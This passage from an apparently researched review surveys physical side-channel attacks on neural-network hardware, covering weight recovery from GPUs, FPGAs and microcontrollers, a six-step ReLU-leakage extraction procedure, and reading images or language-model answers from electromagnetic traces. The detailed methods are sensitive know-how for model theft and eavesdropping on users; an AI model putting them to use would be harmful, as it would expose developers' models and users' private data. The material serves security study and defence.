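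The researchers also recovered biases from the 16-bit network, after adding some to a layer that normally has none. They could not do the same for the 8-bit network, because it stored its biases as 32-bit numbers and they did not have the computing power to try every possible value. They thought extracting a full model was beyond their own resources but within reach of a well-funded company or state.

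Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommended that users follow guidelines to prevent physical access and information leakage. This advice is reasonable for someone who keeps a Jetson in a locked room, but it is of little use to a manufacturer that sells products containing one, because buyers have physical access to the device.

### How parallel computation hides a weight

*Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, a study by Brosch, Probst and colleagues, examines how many multiplications a chip has to perform at once before CPA fails. The researchers built a simple accelerator on an FPGA, in which each unit handles one neuron of a fully connected layer. In every clock cycle, all units receive the same input and multiply it by their own weights. The attacker measures the power use of the whole chip but can predict only one unit's share, since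 guessing the weights in all units at once would take far too long.

The other units respond to the same input as the target, so their power use partly rises and falls with the target's instead of adding only random noise. After the first multiplication, a unit with a weight of 3 and one with a weight of 6 would produce exactly the same pattern, as in the worked example.

Brosch and colleagues first simulated the attack without measurement noise. A wrong guess began to beat the correct one at about ten units on the first product and at about 15 on later totals. Since the simulated traces had no noise, an attacker could not solve this problem by recording more traces.

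The real FPGA was harder to attack. With only one unit, about 20,000 traces were enough to recover the first two weights together, but the correct pair's correlation was only slightly higher than the best wrong pair's (about 0.79 versus 0.77). The first weight could not be recovered alone because the signal was dominated by the chip loading the next input at the same moment. Once about eight units ran in parallel, the researchers could not reliably recover any weights, even with 100,000 traces. Results were similar with weights from a trained network.

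The researchers ran the FPGA at only 1 MHz, because at higher speeds the capacitors on the power line blurred the power signals from successive clock cycles together. Most products run far faster, so measuring their overall power use would probably be harder still.

These limits apply to an attacker who measures the whole chip while its units share an input. A small electromagnetic probe may pick up signals from only a few units at a time. If the units process different inputs, their noise is largely independent, and more traces can average it out. In a convolution on a GPU, many threads apply the same weight to different parts of the image. This may be why BarraCUDA worked with hundreds of threads and a probe in the power-supply circuit, although it required very many traces.

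### Kraken: predicting a group of threads

If several threads use the same weight at once, an attacker can predict what they all compute from a single guess at that weight. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) used this to attack the Tensor Cores of a Jetson Orin Nano. These are the parts of the GPU built for multiplying matrices, and large networks rely on them heavily. BarraCUDA had attacked the GPU's general-purpose cores.

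Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps, whose threads normally carry out the same instruction together. In the network under attack, one Tensor Core instruction combined each weight with 16 different inputs and updated 16 totals. BarraCUDA's leakage model would predict the change in one of these totals and leave the other 15 as noise. *Kraken* adds up all 16:

P = HD(s₁, s₁′) + HD(s₂, s₂′) + … + HD(s₁₆, s₁₆′)

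HD is the Hamming distance, and each pair s and s′ is the value of one total before and after the instruction. The attacker still guesses only one weight, but the prediction now covers much more of the chip's activity.

The same weight also appears at several moments in a trace, because a kernel slides across the whole image. Horvath and colleagues combined these moments too. For two uses of a weight, they added the predictions, then correlated that sum with the square of the summed measurements. They did the same with three uses. They took the idea from attacks on masking, but used it to reduce the number of traces needed. The method does not depend on the GPU's design and should work on other hardware.

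The researchers also found a better place for the probe. Removing the heat sink exposes the Orin Nano's silicon, which infrared light can pass through. They photographed the chip in infrared, identified the GPU's processing blocks from their repeating layout, and searched only near those blocks.

The test network had two convolutional layers with 8-bit weights. The researchers attacked the first layer, which had 32 kernels of nine weights each, and recovered all 288 weights. They again chose the inputs. Each result depended on four weights from a kernel, so they set three of the four inputs to zero and varied the fourth. Without control over the inputs, an attacker would have to guess 32 bits at a time and would probably need more traces.

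*Kraken* gives two averages for the number of traces needed to recover a weight, 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next, so it is unclear how many the attack needs. It contrasts both figures with the "millions" that BarraCUDA needed, but BarraCUDA had also averaged 300,000 for 8-bit weights on the same type of board. By that comparison, *Kraken* needed either as many traces or a third as many. It was still an advance, because the Tensor Cores do more work in parallel and the GPU ran at 920 MHz instead of 625 MHz.

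Combining several uses of a weight seems to further reduce the number of traces needed. With three uses combined, the correct value of one weight ranked first among the candidates after just over 10,000 traces. This result covers only a single weight, however, and the researchers say that probe position still matters most.

### Signals from a metre away

Horvath and colleagues also tested whether weights affect the signal at a distance. They ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, on a desktop graphics card, the Nvidia RTX 4090. They replaced the probe with an antenna and a radio receiver tuned to the card's clock frequency, and measured the signal either 25 cm from the chip or 100 cm away behind glass.

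Developers often adapt a public model with a method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. To steal the adapted model, a thief would have to recover only the additional weights, because the original ones are public.

The researchers first repeated the test with fixed and random weights. Using 300,000 traces, they found that changing a single weight measurably affected the signal. For at least one of these tests, they recorded the traces from 25 cm away with no glass in between. As on the Jetson, this shows that information about the weight leaks, but not that anyone can recover the weight.

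The attempt to recover weights from 100 cm was much more limited than the one on the Jetson. Each result in the Tensor Cores depended on eight weights, and the researchers assumed that the attacker already knew seven of them, which left 5,106 candidates for the eighth. They recorded 500 traces for each of 4,000 inputs, or 2 million in all, and averaged the traces for each input. They tested one weight in each of three matrices, and the correct values ranked first, fifth and twelfth among the candidates.

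These rankings would be very unlikely by chance, so some information about the weights reaches the antenna. But the attack correctly identified only one weight out of three, even when given seven neighbouring weights. Horvath and colleagues call the attack a proof of concept and say exploiting the leak is not yet practical.

A real attacker would not know the other seven weights. The researchers suggest holding the inputs for those weights constant, so that together they contribute a single unknown number. The attacker would guess this number along with the eighth weight, which could mean trying up to 2⁴⁴ combinations for each weight recovered. Holding those inputs constant would also be difficult, because a language model converts each piece of text into a fixed list of numbers before the first multiplication. An attacker can choose the text but cannot freely choose the individual numbers.

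## Can a whole trained model be recovered this way?

To recover a whole model, an attacker has to recover every weight, and each result depends on the earlier ones. *Guess My Weight* describes an attack on the first weight, a 32-bit number, of a network with only 67 weights on a small ARM microcontroller running at 7.37 MHz. The researchers chose the input that the chip multiplied by this weight. They had already recorded 50,000 traces on the same board with known random weights to learn the average signal for each Hamming weight of the product. With 171 traces of the target network, they recovered all 32 bits in 99 of 100 trials.

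Values close to the true weight were easy to rule out. In one test, seven traces were enough to reject the 1,024 nearest values. Values equal to half, a quarter or a sixteenth of the true weight were much harder to reject, because dividing by a power of two changes only the exponent. The researchers did not attack the other 66 weights.

Batina and colleagues copied entire networks from microcontrollers, but the networks were simple and the chips were slow. On graphics processors, attackers have so far recovered weights from only the first one or two layers.

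### An attacker with perfect measurements

Qaiss and colleagues tested how much of a complete, trained network CPA could recover with perfect measurements. They simulated noise-free traces that contained the exact Hamming weight or Hamming distance at every step of every running total. They assumed the attacker knew the architecture and did not have to recover the settings of the batch normalisation layers.

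The main target was an image classifier with six convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and about 550,000 16-bit floating-point weights. It correctly classified 84.45% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. The attack recovered the weights in order and used each recovered layer to calculate the inputs to the next, so a mistake in one weight could cause mistakes in later ones.

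The same kind of noise-free attack recovers the full key of the cipher AES from fewer than ten traces, but 150,000 traces were not enough to recover every weight in the network exactly. The attack recovered the first and last layers perfectly with relatively few traces. Errors persisted in the layers between them, falling especially slowly in the second and fourth convolutional layers and the first fully connected one.

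### Why weights are harder to tell apart than key bytes

CPA identifies a weight by how the signal changes from one input to the next, so it needs inputs that produce different values inside the chip. A cipher provides this variation because it is meant to make its output look random, and even similar inputs soon lead to very different values. A classifier's layers instead gradually discard the differences between inputs, because the classifier must give the same answer for thousands of different pictures of cats. If the input to a weight is always zero, the weight never affects the total and no number of traces can reveal it.

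With 10,000 traces, random-pixel images led to more errors than natural images in nearly every layer, and the gap widened in the deeper ones. Earlier attacks had mostly used random inputs. Someone who owns a smart camera can easily supply natural images, but suitable inputs for a medical-scan model might be harder to get.

The second difficulty is rounding. A 16-bit floating-point format represents small numbers more finely than large ones. Neighbouring values are about 0.00098 apart between 1 and 2, but about 0.0078 apart between 8 and 16. Suppose the running total is 8, the input is 1, and the attacker has to decide whether the next weight is 1 or its neighbour, 1.00098. The new total should be either 9 or 9.00098, but the format can't represent 9.00098, so the chip rounds it to 9. Both weights then produce the same total and the same signal, so the attacker can't distinguish them even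 with perfect measurements.

A different input can separate them. If the input is 7, the totals are 15 and about 15.0068, and the chip rounds the second to 15.0078. The attacker has to keep recording until such an input appears.

Qaiss and colleagues found that, before any addition, the true weight and its closest rival gave the same product for about a quarter of the inputs. After the chip added the product to its running total, the two results matched about 50% of the time for the second weight in a kernel, and the rate approached 100% for weights near the end of a long sum. The total tends to grow as the chip adds more products, so each new product loses more of its last digits. A neuron in the first fully connected layer adds 2,048 products, which helps explain why that layer was so hard to recover. In *Guess My Weight*, the running total was still zero, so the addition left the product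 unchanged.

The Hamming distance worked better than the Hamming weight throughout, because two different totals were less likely to give the same prediction. Ciphers don't have the rounding problem, because they work with whole numbers and individual bits.

### A copy that works

An attacker does not need to recover every digit of the weights. Making a copy about as accurate as the original took 5,000 noise-free traces with the Hamming distance and 20,000 with the Hamming weight. The copy was nearly as good as the original for computing adversarial examples.

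Rounding helps here because it hides small mistakes, just as it hides the exact weight. Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight in a kernel by the smallest possible step and compared the running totals with and without the change. In more than 80% of cases, the two totals were identical again within a few additions. ReLU removes other errors because it turns every negative total into zero, whether or not the total was correct. Convolutions and max-pooling layers spread errors because each output depends on several inputs, but the ReLU and batch normalisation layers in between reduced them again.

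A wrong sign does more damage. If a neuron receives only positive inputs and zeros, flipping the signs of all its weights also flips the signs of all its totals. In floating point, this changes only the sign bit, so the predicted signal stays almost the same. With 6,000 and 7,000 traces, such a mistake in the last layer made the copy consistently misclassify one of the ten classes. An attacker can notice this with a few labelled pictures and flip the signs back. A wrong sign in an earlier layer leads to much lower correlations in the next layer, where the attacker can detect it.

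### Deeper networks

Qaiss and colleagues repeated the noise-free attack on two larger networks, also trained to classify CIFAR-10 pictures.

| Network | Layers to recover | Weights | Accuracy of the original | Traces for a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 8 | About 550,000 | 84.45% | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | About 9.7 million | 92.78% | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | About 11 million | 92.59% | More than 200,000 |

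Even for VGG-11, the researchers had to change their method. They first attacked each convolutional weight at only one position in the image, but in the deeper layers some positions received almost nothing but zeros. The attack failed with 40,000 traces until they chose, for each weight, the position with the most varied inputs.

They conclude that the number of traces grows exponentially with depth. In VGG-11, 500 traces were enough for an approximate copy of the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth. This contradicts Horvath and colleagues, who had expected BarraCUDA to attack more layers without needing more traces. Depth also seems to matter more than size, since VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights. But three networks are limited evidence for a rule. If the number had kept doubling with every layer, VGG-11 would have needed about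 256,000 traces by its eleventh layer, but it needed only 20,000.

The attack on ResNet-18 got as far as the second-to-last layer before it failed. The calculation took about 2,400 hours on graphics processors, which would cost a little over $5,000 to rent. A competitor could afford several times that for a valuable model. If attackers had noise-free traces, a network of this size would probably not be safe.

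### Using the layers that can be recovered

An attacker can tell roughly where the recovery starts to fail. In a well-recovered layer, the best candidate for each weight has a clearly higher correlation than the others, and this lead shrinks sharply when the attack stops working. The attacker can then keep the recovered layers, give the remaining ones random weights, and train the network on labelled images.

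Qaiss and colleagues tried this with all three networks and measured how much training data it took to come within 1.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy. The more layers they had recovered, the fewer pictures they needed. This makes sense because the early layers already detect useful patterns, so the attacker only has to train the layers that use them.

In these tests, the labelled pictures came from CIFAR-10, the same dataset used to train the original model. A real attacker might not have such suitable data. They could collect similar pictures and label them with the device's outputs, but they would probably need more pictures.

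Knowing part of the architecture can help an attacker train a surrogate model even without any of the original's weights. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Extraction of Deep Learning Models via Side-Channel Attacks on Edge/Endpoint Devices*, trained surrogates on the answers of a hidden image classifier. They found that the size of the input image mattered more than the choice of layers. In one test, where the hidden model took 32 × 32 pixel images, a surrogate with the same input size reached 88% of its accuracy. A surrogate built for 224 × 224 pixels reached 43% or 16%, depending on how the researchers resized the test images.

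### What noise does to the attack

Even modest noise greatly increases the number of traces the attack needs. Qaiss and colleagues added random noise to the simulated traces and measured its standard deviation in bits, the same unit as the signal. At a standard deviation of 4 bits, recovering a working copy of the small classifier took about 200,000 traces instead of 5,000. At 8 bits it took about 400,000, and at 16 bits even 800,000 were not enough.

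Researchers estimated the noise in a real measurement by simulating the BarraCUDA attack on the Jetson Nano with different amounts of noise until the simulation did about as well as the real attack. This gave a noise level of 850. For comparison, the Hamming weight of a 16-bit number can vary by at most 16. The estimate is indirect because they could not calculate the noise from the published BarraCUDA data.

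They then kept this noise level and used 12.24 million traces, but made the conditions more like those of a real theft:

| | BarraCUDA's conditions | Conditions closer to a real theft |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Random, between −5 and 5 | Trained |
| Inputs | Random | Natural images |
| Earlier weights used in the calculation | The true ones | The ones the attack had recovered |
| First-layer weights recovered exactly | 85.76% | 33.9% |
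| Second-layer weights recovered exactly | 76.39% | 1.74% |

BarraCUDA used the true values of all earlier weights when attacking each new one, so errors could not accumulate. This is a reasonable way to test whether a particular weight leaks, but an attacker would not have those values.

The random weights probably also made the first two layers easier to recover. Weights drawn evenly from −5 to 5 are mostly large. Many trained weights are close to zero, so their products are small compared with the running total and rounding removes more of them. But the simulation changed the weights, the inputs and the treatment of errors at once, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Errors from earlier layers cannot explain the drop in the first layer, which receives the original images, but errors within the same kernel might.

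Deeper in the network, random weights have the opposite effect. When Qaiss and colleagues gave the small classifier random weights between −5 and 5, the values grew from layer to layer until they exceeded what 16 bits can represent. With the smaller random weights that developers normally use to start training, the values shrank towards zero. In both cases, the noise-free attack recovered nothing correctly from the fourth or fifth convolutional layer onwards. An untrained network is therefore a poor substitute for a trained one when testing the attack, at any depth.

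The number of traces that CPA needs usually grows with the square of the noise. By that rule, an increase in noise from 8 to 850 would raise the number of traces needed from 400,000 to about 4.5 billion. BarraCUDA recorded roughly two million traces a day, so recording that many would take about six years, for a classifier that is small by current standards.

That figure is only a rough guide. The first layer of Qaiss and colleagues' classifier uses every weight at 1,024 positions, but they used only one position per weight in each trace. Combining several uses of a weight, as in *Kraken*, might reduce the number of traces needed. But Horvath and colleagues describe extracting all layers as a challenging problem, mainly because of the computing power it would take.

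### Watching which neurons are active

Another approach, which comes from cryptanalytic attacks, solves for the weights instead of guessing them. The attacker queries the network to find critical points, which are inputs at which a ReLU neuron switches on or off. At a critical point, the neuron's total is zero, which gives the attacker an equation for its weights.

Small networks can be recovered whole this way. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) describes an attack that needs only the winning label and tests it on networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs.

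Larger networks are harder to attack in this way. The answers do not show which neuron has switched, and a pooling layer may hide the change completely. Some neurons rarely switch. Later researchers cite *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) as showing that the number of queries needed for these neurons grows exponentially with depth.

Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2026), in *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, use an electromagnetic probe to see directly whether a neuron is active. They attacked an ARM Cortex-M7 microcontroller running software from the chip's manufacturer. To compute a ReLU, the software creates a 32-bit mask that is all ones if the neuron's total is positive and all zeros if it is negative. This takes the same time in both cases, which *Leaky Nets* had recommended as a precaution against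 timing attacks. But the two masks differ in all 32 bits, which is much easier to detect than a small difference between two weights.

The attack has six steps:

1. Record the ReLU computations for many random inputs, and let a clustering algorithm sort the traces into two groups. This requires no profiling device.
2. Find two inputs for which a neuron's traces fall into different groups. Test the point halfway between them, keep the half in which the neuron switches, and repeat until the two inputs are almost identical.
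3. Collect enough critical points to solve the equations for the neuron's weights and bias.
4. Find out which of the two groups means "active".
5. Use the finished layer to calculate the inputs to the next one, and start again.
6. Train the last layer on the recorded inputs and the device's answers, since it has no ReLU to observe.

For step 3, take a neuron with two inputs and the critical points (1, 2) and (3, 1). The weights and bias must satisfy

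w₁ + 2w₂ + b = 0 and 3w₁ + w₂ + b = 0

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 2w₁ = w₂, so w₁, w₂ and b are in the ratio 1 : 2 : −5. The equations do not determine the size of the weights, but the next layer can compensate for that. The sign matters because −1, −2 and 5 would make the neuron active for the inputs where it should be inactive, and inactive where it should be active.

Recovering the signs takes very little extra work. All neurons use the same ReLU code, so their traces fall into the same two groups, and the attacker has to choose only once per layer which group is which. If the choice is wrong, the equations for the next layer are inconsistent.

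The probe also helps with neurons that rarely switch. If a neuron is almost always off, the attacker can replace it with zero. If it is almost always on, it passes its total to the next layer unchanged, so the attacker can recover its weights as part of that layer's equations.

### How good these copies are

Coqueret and colleagues report results for two networks with 32-bit weights. For a shortened version of MobileNet with 5,234 parameters, the attack took about 400,000 queries, and the copy gave the same answer as the original for 88.4% of 10,000 test pictures. For a fully connected network with 1.7 million parameters, the attack took about 67 million queries, and the copy agreed with the original on 93.2%. A surrogate trained only on the queries and answers from the MobileNet attack agreed with the original on just 21.1%.

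Most of the remaining disagreement came from the last layer. When the researchers combined the other recovered layers of MobileNet with the original last layer, agreement rose to 99.56%. An attacker who could recover that layer by another method would have an almost perfect copy.

However, these figures assume that the probe always identifies a neuron's state correctly. In the actual measurements of 12 neurons, a single trace was right 85.9% of the time. Finding one critical point takes about 40 such decisions, and a single mistake can ruin the search. At 85.9%, only about 0.2% of searches would succeed. A majority vote over 13 traces raises each decision's accuracy to 99.9%, at which 96.1% of searches would succeed.

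The attack would therefore take about 13 times as many inferences. At ten inferences a second, it would take about six days for the shortened MobileNet and nearly three years for the larger network. Some critical points would still be wrong, including around 120 of the roughly 3,000 needed for a neuron in the larger network's first layer. Coqueret and colleagues suggest collecting extra points and discarding those that don't fit, but they did not test this.

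The larger network would not have fitted into the microcontroller's own memory either, because its weights take up almost 7 MB and the chip has 2 MB of flash. The result shows that the mathematics works for a network of that size, but gives little indication of how an attack on a real product would go.

Small errors also grow from layer to layer. In the shortened MobileNet, the largest weight error was about 0.000002 in the first layer and 0.05 in the last hidden layer. Recovering a much deeper network might require more than 32-bit precision, or a way to correct the weights as the attack proceeds.

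The search also requires very fine control over the input, because the attacker may have to halve the distance between two inputs dozens of times. A product that accepts only pictures with 256 brightness levels per pixel would not allow such small steps. The researchers did not test the method on networks with integer weights, or on chips that compute many neurons at once, such as graphics processors, where the signals from many ReLU computations would overlap.

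### Integer weights and small additions to public models

Qaiss and colleagues studied only floating-point networks, and they note that integer networks may be easier to attack. This gap is significant for edge devices, many of which store weights as 8-bit integers. The 8-bit networks in the BarraCUDA experiments added their products in a 32-bit register, where whole numbers need no rounding, so neighbouring weight values give different totals for every input except zero. Each weight also has only 256 possible values.

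The noise and the loss of variety in deeper layers would remain. On a Jetson, each step in those layers also combines four weights, and the attacker can no longer directly set three of the four inputs to zero, because the network itself produces them. Horvath and colleagues suggest, but did not test, recording random inputs and keeping only the traces in which the right three values happen to be zero. ReLU produces many zeros, so this could work. If each value were zero half the time, independently of the others, one trace in eight would be usable, and 300,000 usable traces would require 2.4 million recordings.

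An attacker can also learn a little about the weights from an integer format before measuring anything. Developers often choose the scale so that the largest weight in a block maps to the largest available integer. The attacker then knows that each block contains at least one such value, but not where it is.

A model with only a small private part might also be easier to steal. If a developer has adapted a public language model with LoRA, the attacker already knows most of the weights. For a layer with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs, a typical LoRA addition might have about 33,000 weights, compared with 4.2 million in the layer itself. Recovering the smaller set takes much less computation. However, developers usually add LoRA weights throughout the model, so errors in the first layers could still affect the later ones. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues attacked only weights of the public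 model, not LoRA weights.

*SNIFF* targets image classifiers whose only private layer is the last. Errors from recovering earlier layers are not a problem in this case, since those layers are not private. The last layer was also among the quickest to recover in the noise-free simulation. Qaiss and colleagues did not test this case with realistic noise.

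## Can an observer read what the user gives the model and what it answers?

When the secret is a user's photograph, recording or question, the victim is the user instead of the developer, and the model may be public. The attacker has to measure another person's device while that person is using it.

Knowing the model helps, but the attacker can usually record each input only once. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues point out that a security camera never films exactly the same frame twice. Recovering a single weight from a Jetson took hundreds of thousands of traces, and an attacker can't ask a user to repeat a question that often. The attacker can still prepare by recording any number of known inputs on a profiling device.

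### Recovering pictures

In 2018, Batina and colleagues recovered a network's input from a single trace by cutting it into many shorter ones. In a fully connected layer, the chip multiplies the same input by a different weight for each neuron. If the layer has 40 neurons, one trace contains 40 multiplications of an unknown input by 40 known weights. The attacker treats them as 40 short traces and runs correlation power analysis with the roles of weight and input swapped. On an 8-bit microcontroller, about 20 multiplications were enough to recover the input.

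That method requires the weights. In *I Know What You See*, Wei, Luo and colleagues (2018) recovered pictures without them by measuring the power use of an FPGA that classified handwritten digits. The network's first layer moved a kernel across the picture, one position per clock cycle. Over a plain background, the pixels under the kernel stay the same between cycles, so few wires switch and the chip uses less power. The researchers marked the low-power positions as background, which left the outline of the digit. A separate classifier recognised 81.6% of the outlines recovered with a 3 × 3 kernel, but only 64.6% of those recovered with a 5 × 5 kernel, which made the strokes look thicker.

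An attacker who could first run 300 known pictures on the accelerator could also recover shades of grey, and the classifier then recognised 89.8% of the recovered pictures. A cruder version of this method was off by about 3 brightness levels per pixel on a scale of 0 to 255, but the classifier recognised only 15% of its pictures because important parts of the strokes were missing. Wei and colleagues also recovered the shape of a breast from a mammogram. They expected the outline method to fail on pictures with a busy background.

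In *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*, Etim, Erol and Szefer (2026) recovered grey pictures from power measurements, then enlarged them and used trained models to add colour, producing pictures of 224 × 224 pixels. Their attacker needs no physical access but must have a circuit on the same FPGA as the victim. In this test, the victim circuit computed only the network's first layer. The researchers warn that their software adds plausible detail that was never in the measurements.

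In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues used an electromagnetic probe and a generative network (one trained to produce new pictures) to reconstruct pictures processed by Google's Edge TPU. The Edge TPU is a commercial chip, so this result is closer to a real product than most. The same caution applies here, because a generated face can look convincing and still be the wrong person's.

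### Recognising what a picture shows

Liu, van Hoek and colleagues (2025) argue in *Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions Through Physical Side Channel* that learning whether a patient has a certain disease violates the patient's privacy, even without seeing the full report. Their attack, ScaAR, therefore tries to identify only the class of an input, such as "dog" for a picture of a dog.

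The researchers recorded one electromagnetic trace for each of 10,000 to 13,000 pictures. They used 90% of the traces to train and validate a small classifier and the rest to test it. The attacker doesn't need to know the victim network's architecture or weights. Each picture collection had ten classes, so random guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

| Device | Network | Pictures | Network's own accuracy | Attacker's accuracy |
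|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPGA | Fully connected, 5 layers | Handwritten digits | 84.2% | 45.6% |
| FPGA | ResNet18 | Handwritten digits | 90.8% | 92.8% |
| FPGA | ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 94.1% | 89.4% |
| FPGA | SqueezeNet | Ten classes from ImageNet | 58.1% | 64.5% |
| Raspberry Pi 3 | LeNet5 | CIFAR-10 | 72.4% | 96.3% |

The last result is surprisingly good, because the attacker identified more pictures from the traces of a weak network than ResNet18 did from the pictures themselves. A trace can contain information that the victim network does not use, but probably not this much. The researchers do not describe the order of the recordings. If they recorded the traces for each class together, the attacker's classifier could have learned slow changes in temperature or interference instead of differences between the pictures.

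The FPGA results have better support. The attack failed when Liu and colleagues ran an untrained network on digits, so the signal apparently came from the trained network's computation. After they removed the measurement equipment and set it up again, the attack's accuracy on digits fell only from 84.4% to 80.0%, though they used the same board.

The paper describes an attacker who hides an antenna near a locked phone while the phone labels its owner's photographs, but the experiments did not include a phone. The researchers placed the probe at capacitors on bare circuit boards, slowed the Raspberry Pi 3 to 600 MHz, and ran one inference at a time.

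Liu and colleagues call ScaAR "implementation-agnostic" because the attacker does not have to understand how the device carries out the network. The attacker still has to train a classifier on the same implementation. In *Exploring Semantic Leakage in Edge FPGA Implementations of Neural Networks*, Liu, Miteloudi and colleagues (2026) built one network in four ways on the same type of FPGA. A classifier was right 35% to 40% of the time on the version it was trained on, but usually only about 10% of the time on the others, which is no better than guessing. Buying the same product would normally give an attacker the right version, but an update to the victim's device could make the training useless.

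### How a language model's next word affects the signal

ScaAR also reports a first test on a language model, a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2 running on a Raspberry Pi 5. Longer answers produced longer traces. The signals recorded after the model produced "H", the start of "Happiness", also differed measurably from those recorded after it produced "Sad", the start of "Sadness". Telling two known cases apart is much easier than reading an answer. Alhalawani and colleagues attempted to read answers on the same kind of computer with Llama 3.2 1B, a public model with about a billion parameters.

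A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first processes the whole prompt and then produces its answer one token at a time. For each token, this model runs through 16 large blocks of computation, which end in a list of 2,048 numbers called the hidden state, h. A final matrix multiplication turns h into a score for every token the model knows:

z = Wh

W is a table with one row of 2,048 weights for each of the 128,256 tokens. The device multiplies each number in a token's row by the matching number in h and adds up the products to get the token's score. If h had only two numbers, 2 and −1, a token with the row (1, 0) would score 2, and one with the row (0.5, −2) would score 3. The software converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to pick the next token.

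This step suits an attacker well because W is public and never changes, so differences between recordings of the step should come mainly from h. The device goes through the rows in a regular order and uses every number in h 128,256 times, for about 263 million multiplications per token. At the speed used in the experiment, this took 22.5 milliseconds, long enough to record more than 11 million measurements.

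### Identifying fifty words

In the first attack, the researchers chose 50 words related to health and privacy, such as "cancer", "HIV" and "depression". They asked the model to say only "hello" followed by one of these words, and recorded the final multiplication that produced the word. They made 2,415 recordings for each word.

Classifiers that worked on the raw traces were right only 5% to 7% of the time. The researchers then converted each trace into a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency is at each moment. They took a ResNet-18 that already recognised photographs and trained it further on these pictures. It identified the word from a single trace 97.2% of the time, compared with 2% for random guessing.

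Far fewer recordings would have been enough. Accuracy was 66.1% with 100 training recordings per word and 89% with 250. At 250 per word, an attacker could prepare for 50 words with 12,500 recordings, all made on their own device.

Alhalawani and colleagues hid parts of the spectrogram to find the source of the leak. Hiding a single patch in the middle of the multiplication, at frequencies below 150 MHz, could reduce accuracy to almost zero, while hiding the beginning or end made little difference. This is good evidence that the classifier used the multiplication itself rather than slow changes in temperature between recordings, which would probably have affected the beginning and end too.

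The classifier can only answer with one of its 50 words, even if the model outputs something else. Its confidence was often as high for medical words it was not trained on as for those 50, but lower for common or random words. The researchers suggest that high confidence could therefore reveal a medical topic, though the groups' scores overlapped too much for this to be reliable in a single case.

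### Ranking every possible word

The second attack tries to remove the 50-word limit. A network estimates the hidden state from the trace, and the attacker multiplies this estimate by the public table W to score all 128,256 tokens. For the 50 training words, the correct token ranked first in 94.3% of cases. This attack needed more preparation; it failed completely with 250 traces per word and reached 64.6% with 500.

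The 94.3% result is less impressive than the size of the vocabulary suggests. The prompt always had the same wording, so each word had exactly one hidden state. The network only had to learn these 50 lists of numbers and recognise which one fitted the trace.

Words the network was not trained on are a better test, so the researchers kept 25 words out of the training. At first, the correct token had a median rank of 1,327. Because hidden states have a lot in common whatever the word, the researchers subtracted the average state and trained the network to predict only the difference, which improved the median to 443. They then trained it to score the correct token above the rest of the vocabulary, which improved the median to 54. The correct token was among the top 100 in 67% of cases, compared with less than 0.1% by chance.

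But this version never placed the correct token among the first five. An attacker would get a list of 100 candidates, and about a third of the time the correct token would not be on it.

The median of 54 is also suspiciously close to 50, the number of training words, and two similar versions of the training gave medians of 53 and 55. The network may have put most of those 50 words first whatever the trace, in which case an attacker could cross them out and get a much better list. It may also have favoured health words in general, without learning much from the particular trace. Comparing the results with a fixed list of common health words would help show which explanation is right, but Alhalawani and colleagues do not report such a test.

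### Reconstructing the question

The hidden state also depends on the preceding text, including the user's prompt. The third attack attempts to reconstruct the prompt from the estimated hidden state using another language model. Training this model required no measurements, because the researchers ran more than 2.5 million prompts through the public model on ordinary computers and saved the hidden states.

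In a test on 1,024 prompts, the reconstructed prompt contained the correct health word in 88.7% of cases. Its similarity in meaning to the original averaged 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. For "coping", the reconstruction was "Write 'hello coping' once, with no extra words", although the original request was worded differently. Failed reconstructions sometimes cut the health word short ("influen" for "influenza") or replaced it with another word ("sleep" for "sadness").

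These figures are weak evidence about whether an attacker could reconstruct ordinary questions. Every test prompt asked the model to repeat a word, and the attacker measured the signal just before the model output that word. The secret word in the prompt was therefore also the next word of the answer, which the first attack could already identify. The prompts were also so alike that even a reconstruction with the wrong word would probably score fairly high on similarity. If someone asks whether their headaches could be a sign of cancer, the answer might begin with "Headaches" or "It". Alhalawani and colleagues did not test whether the signal just before that first word would reveal the question.

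### How close this is to a real attack

The attacker's preparation is realistic for a short list of words. The model is public, a Raspberry Pi is easy to buy, and the victim has to produce each word only once. Preparing for a vocabulary of 10,000 words would take about a month, at 250 recordings per word and one recording a second.

Other conditions made the experiment easier than a real attack. The researchers fixed the processor's speed at 1,500 MHz. A Raspberry Pi 5 normally varies its speed and can reach 2,400 MHz, which would shorten the computation and change its frequencies. They also modified the program to send a signal through one of the computer's pins, marking the computation they wanted to record. A real attacker would have to find that computation in the trace. This seems feasible because the prompt and each new token produce clearly visible patterns, but the researchers suggest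 it without having tried it.

The answers were also unusually simple, with two tokens each and the sensitive word always second. The researchers compared hidden states across 17 wordings of the request and found that states for the same word remained more alike than states for different words. But this does not show that a classifier trained on traces from one wording would work on another.

Real answers are longer, which could also help the attacker. The public model can estimate which words are likely to follow each other, so an attacker could use it to choose between candidates, much as Hu and colleagues used the usual order of layers to correct their guesses. Nobody appears to have tested this on electromagnetic traces.

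The researchers report no results from a second board, which is the most important missing test. Their attack assumes that the attacker trains a classifier on one Raspberry Pi and then measures another, but they split a single set of recordings into 70% for training and 15% each for validation and testing. The classifier may therefore have learned features specific to one board or one probe position. They acknowledge that a real attacker would face differences between recording sessions, and suggest training on several sessions. ScaAR reports a small loss after the probe was reinstalled, which is encouraging for an attacker, but it used a different chip and a simpler task.

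### Whether local processing keeps data private

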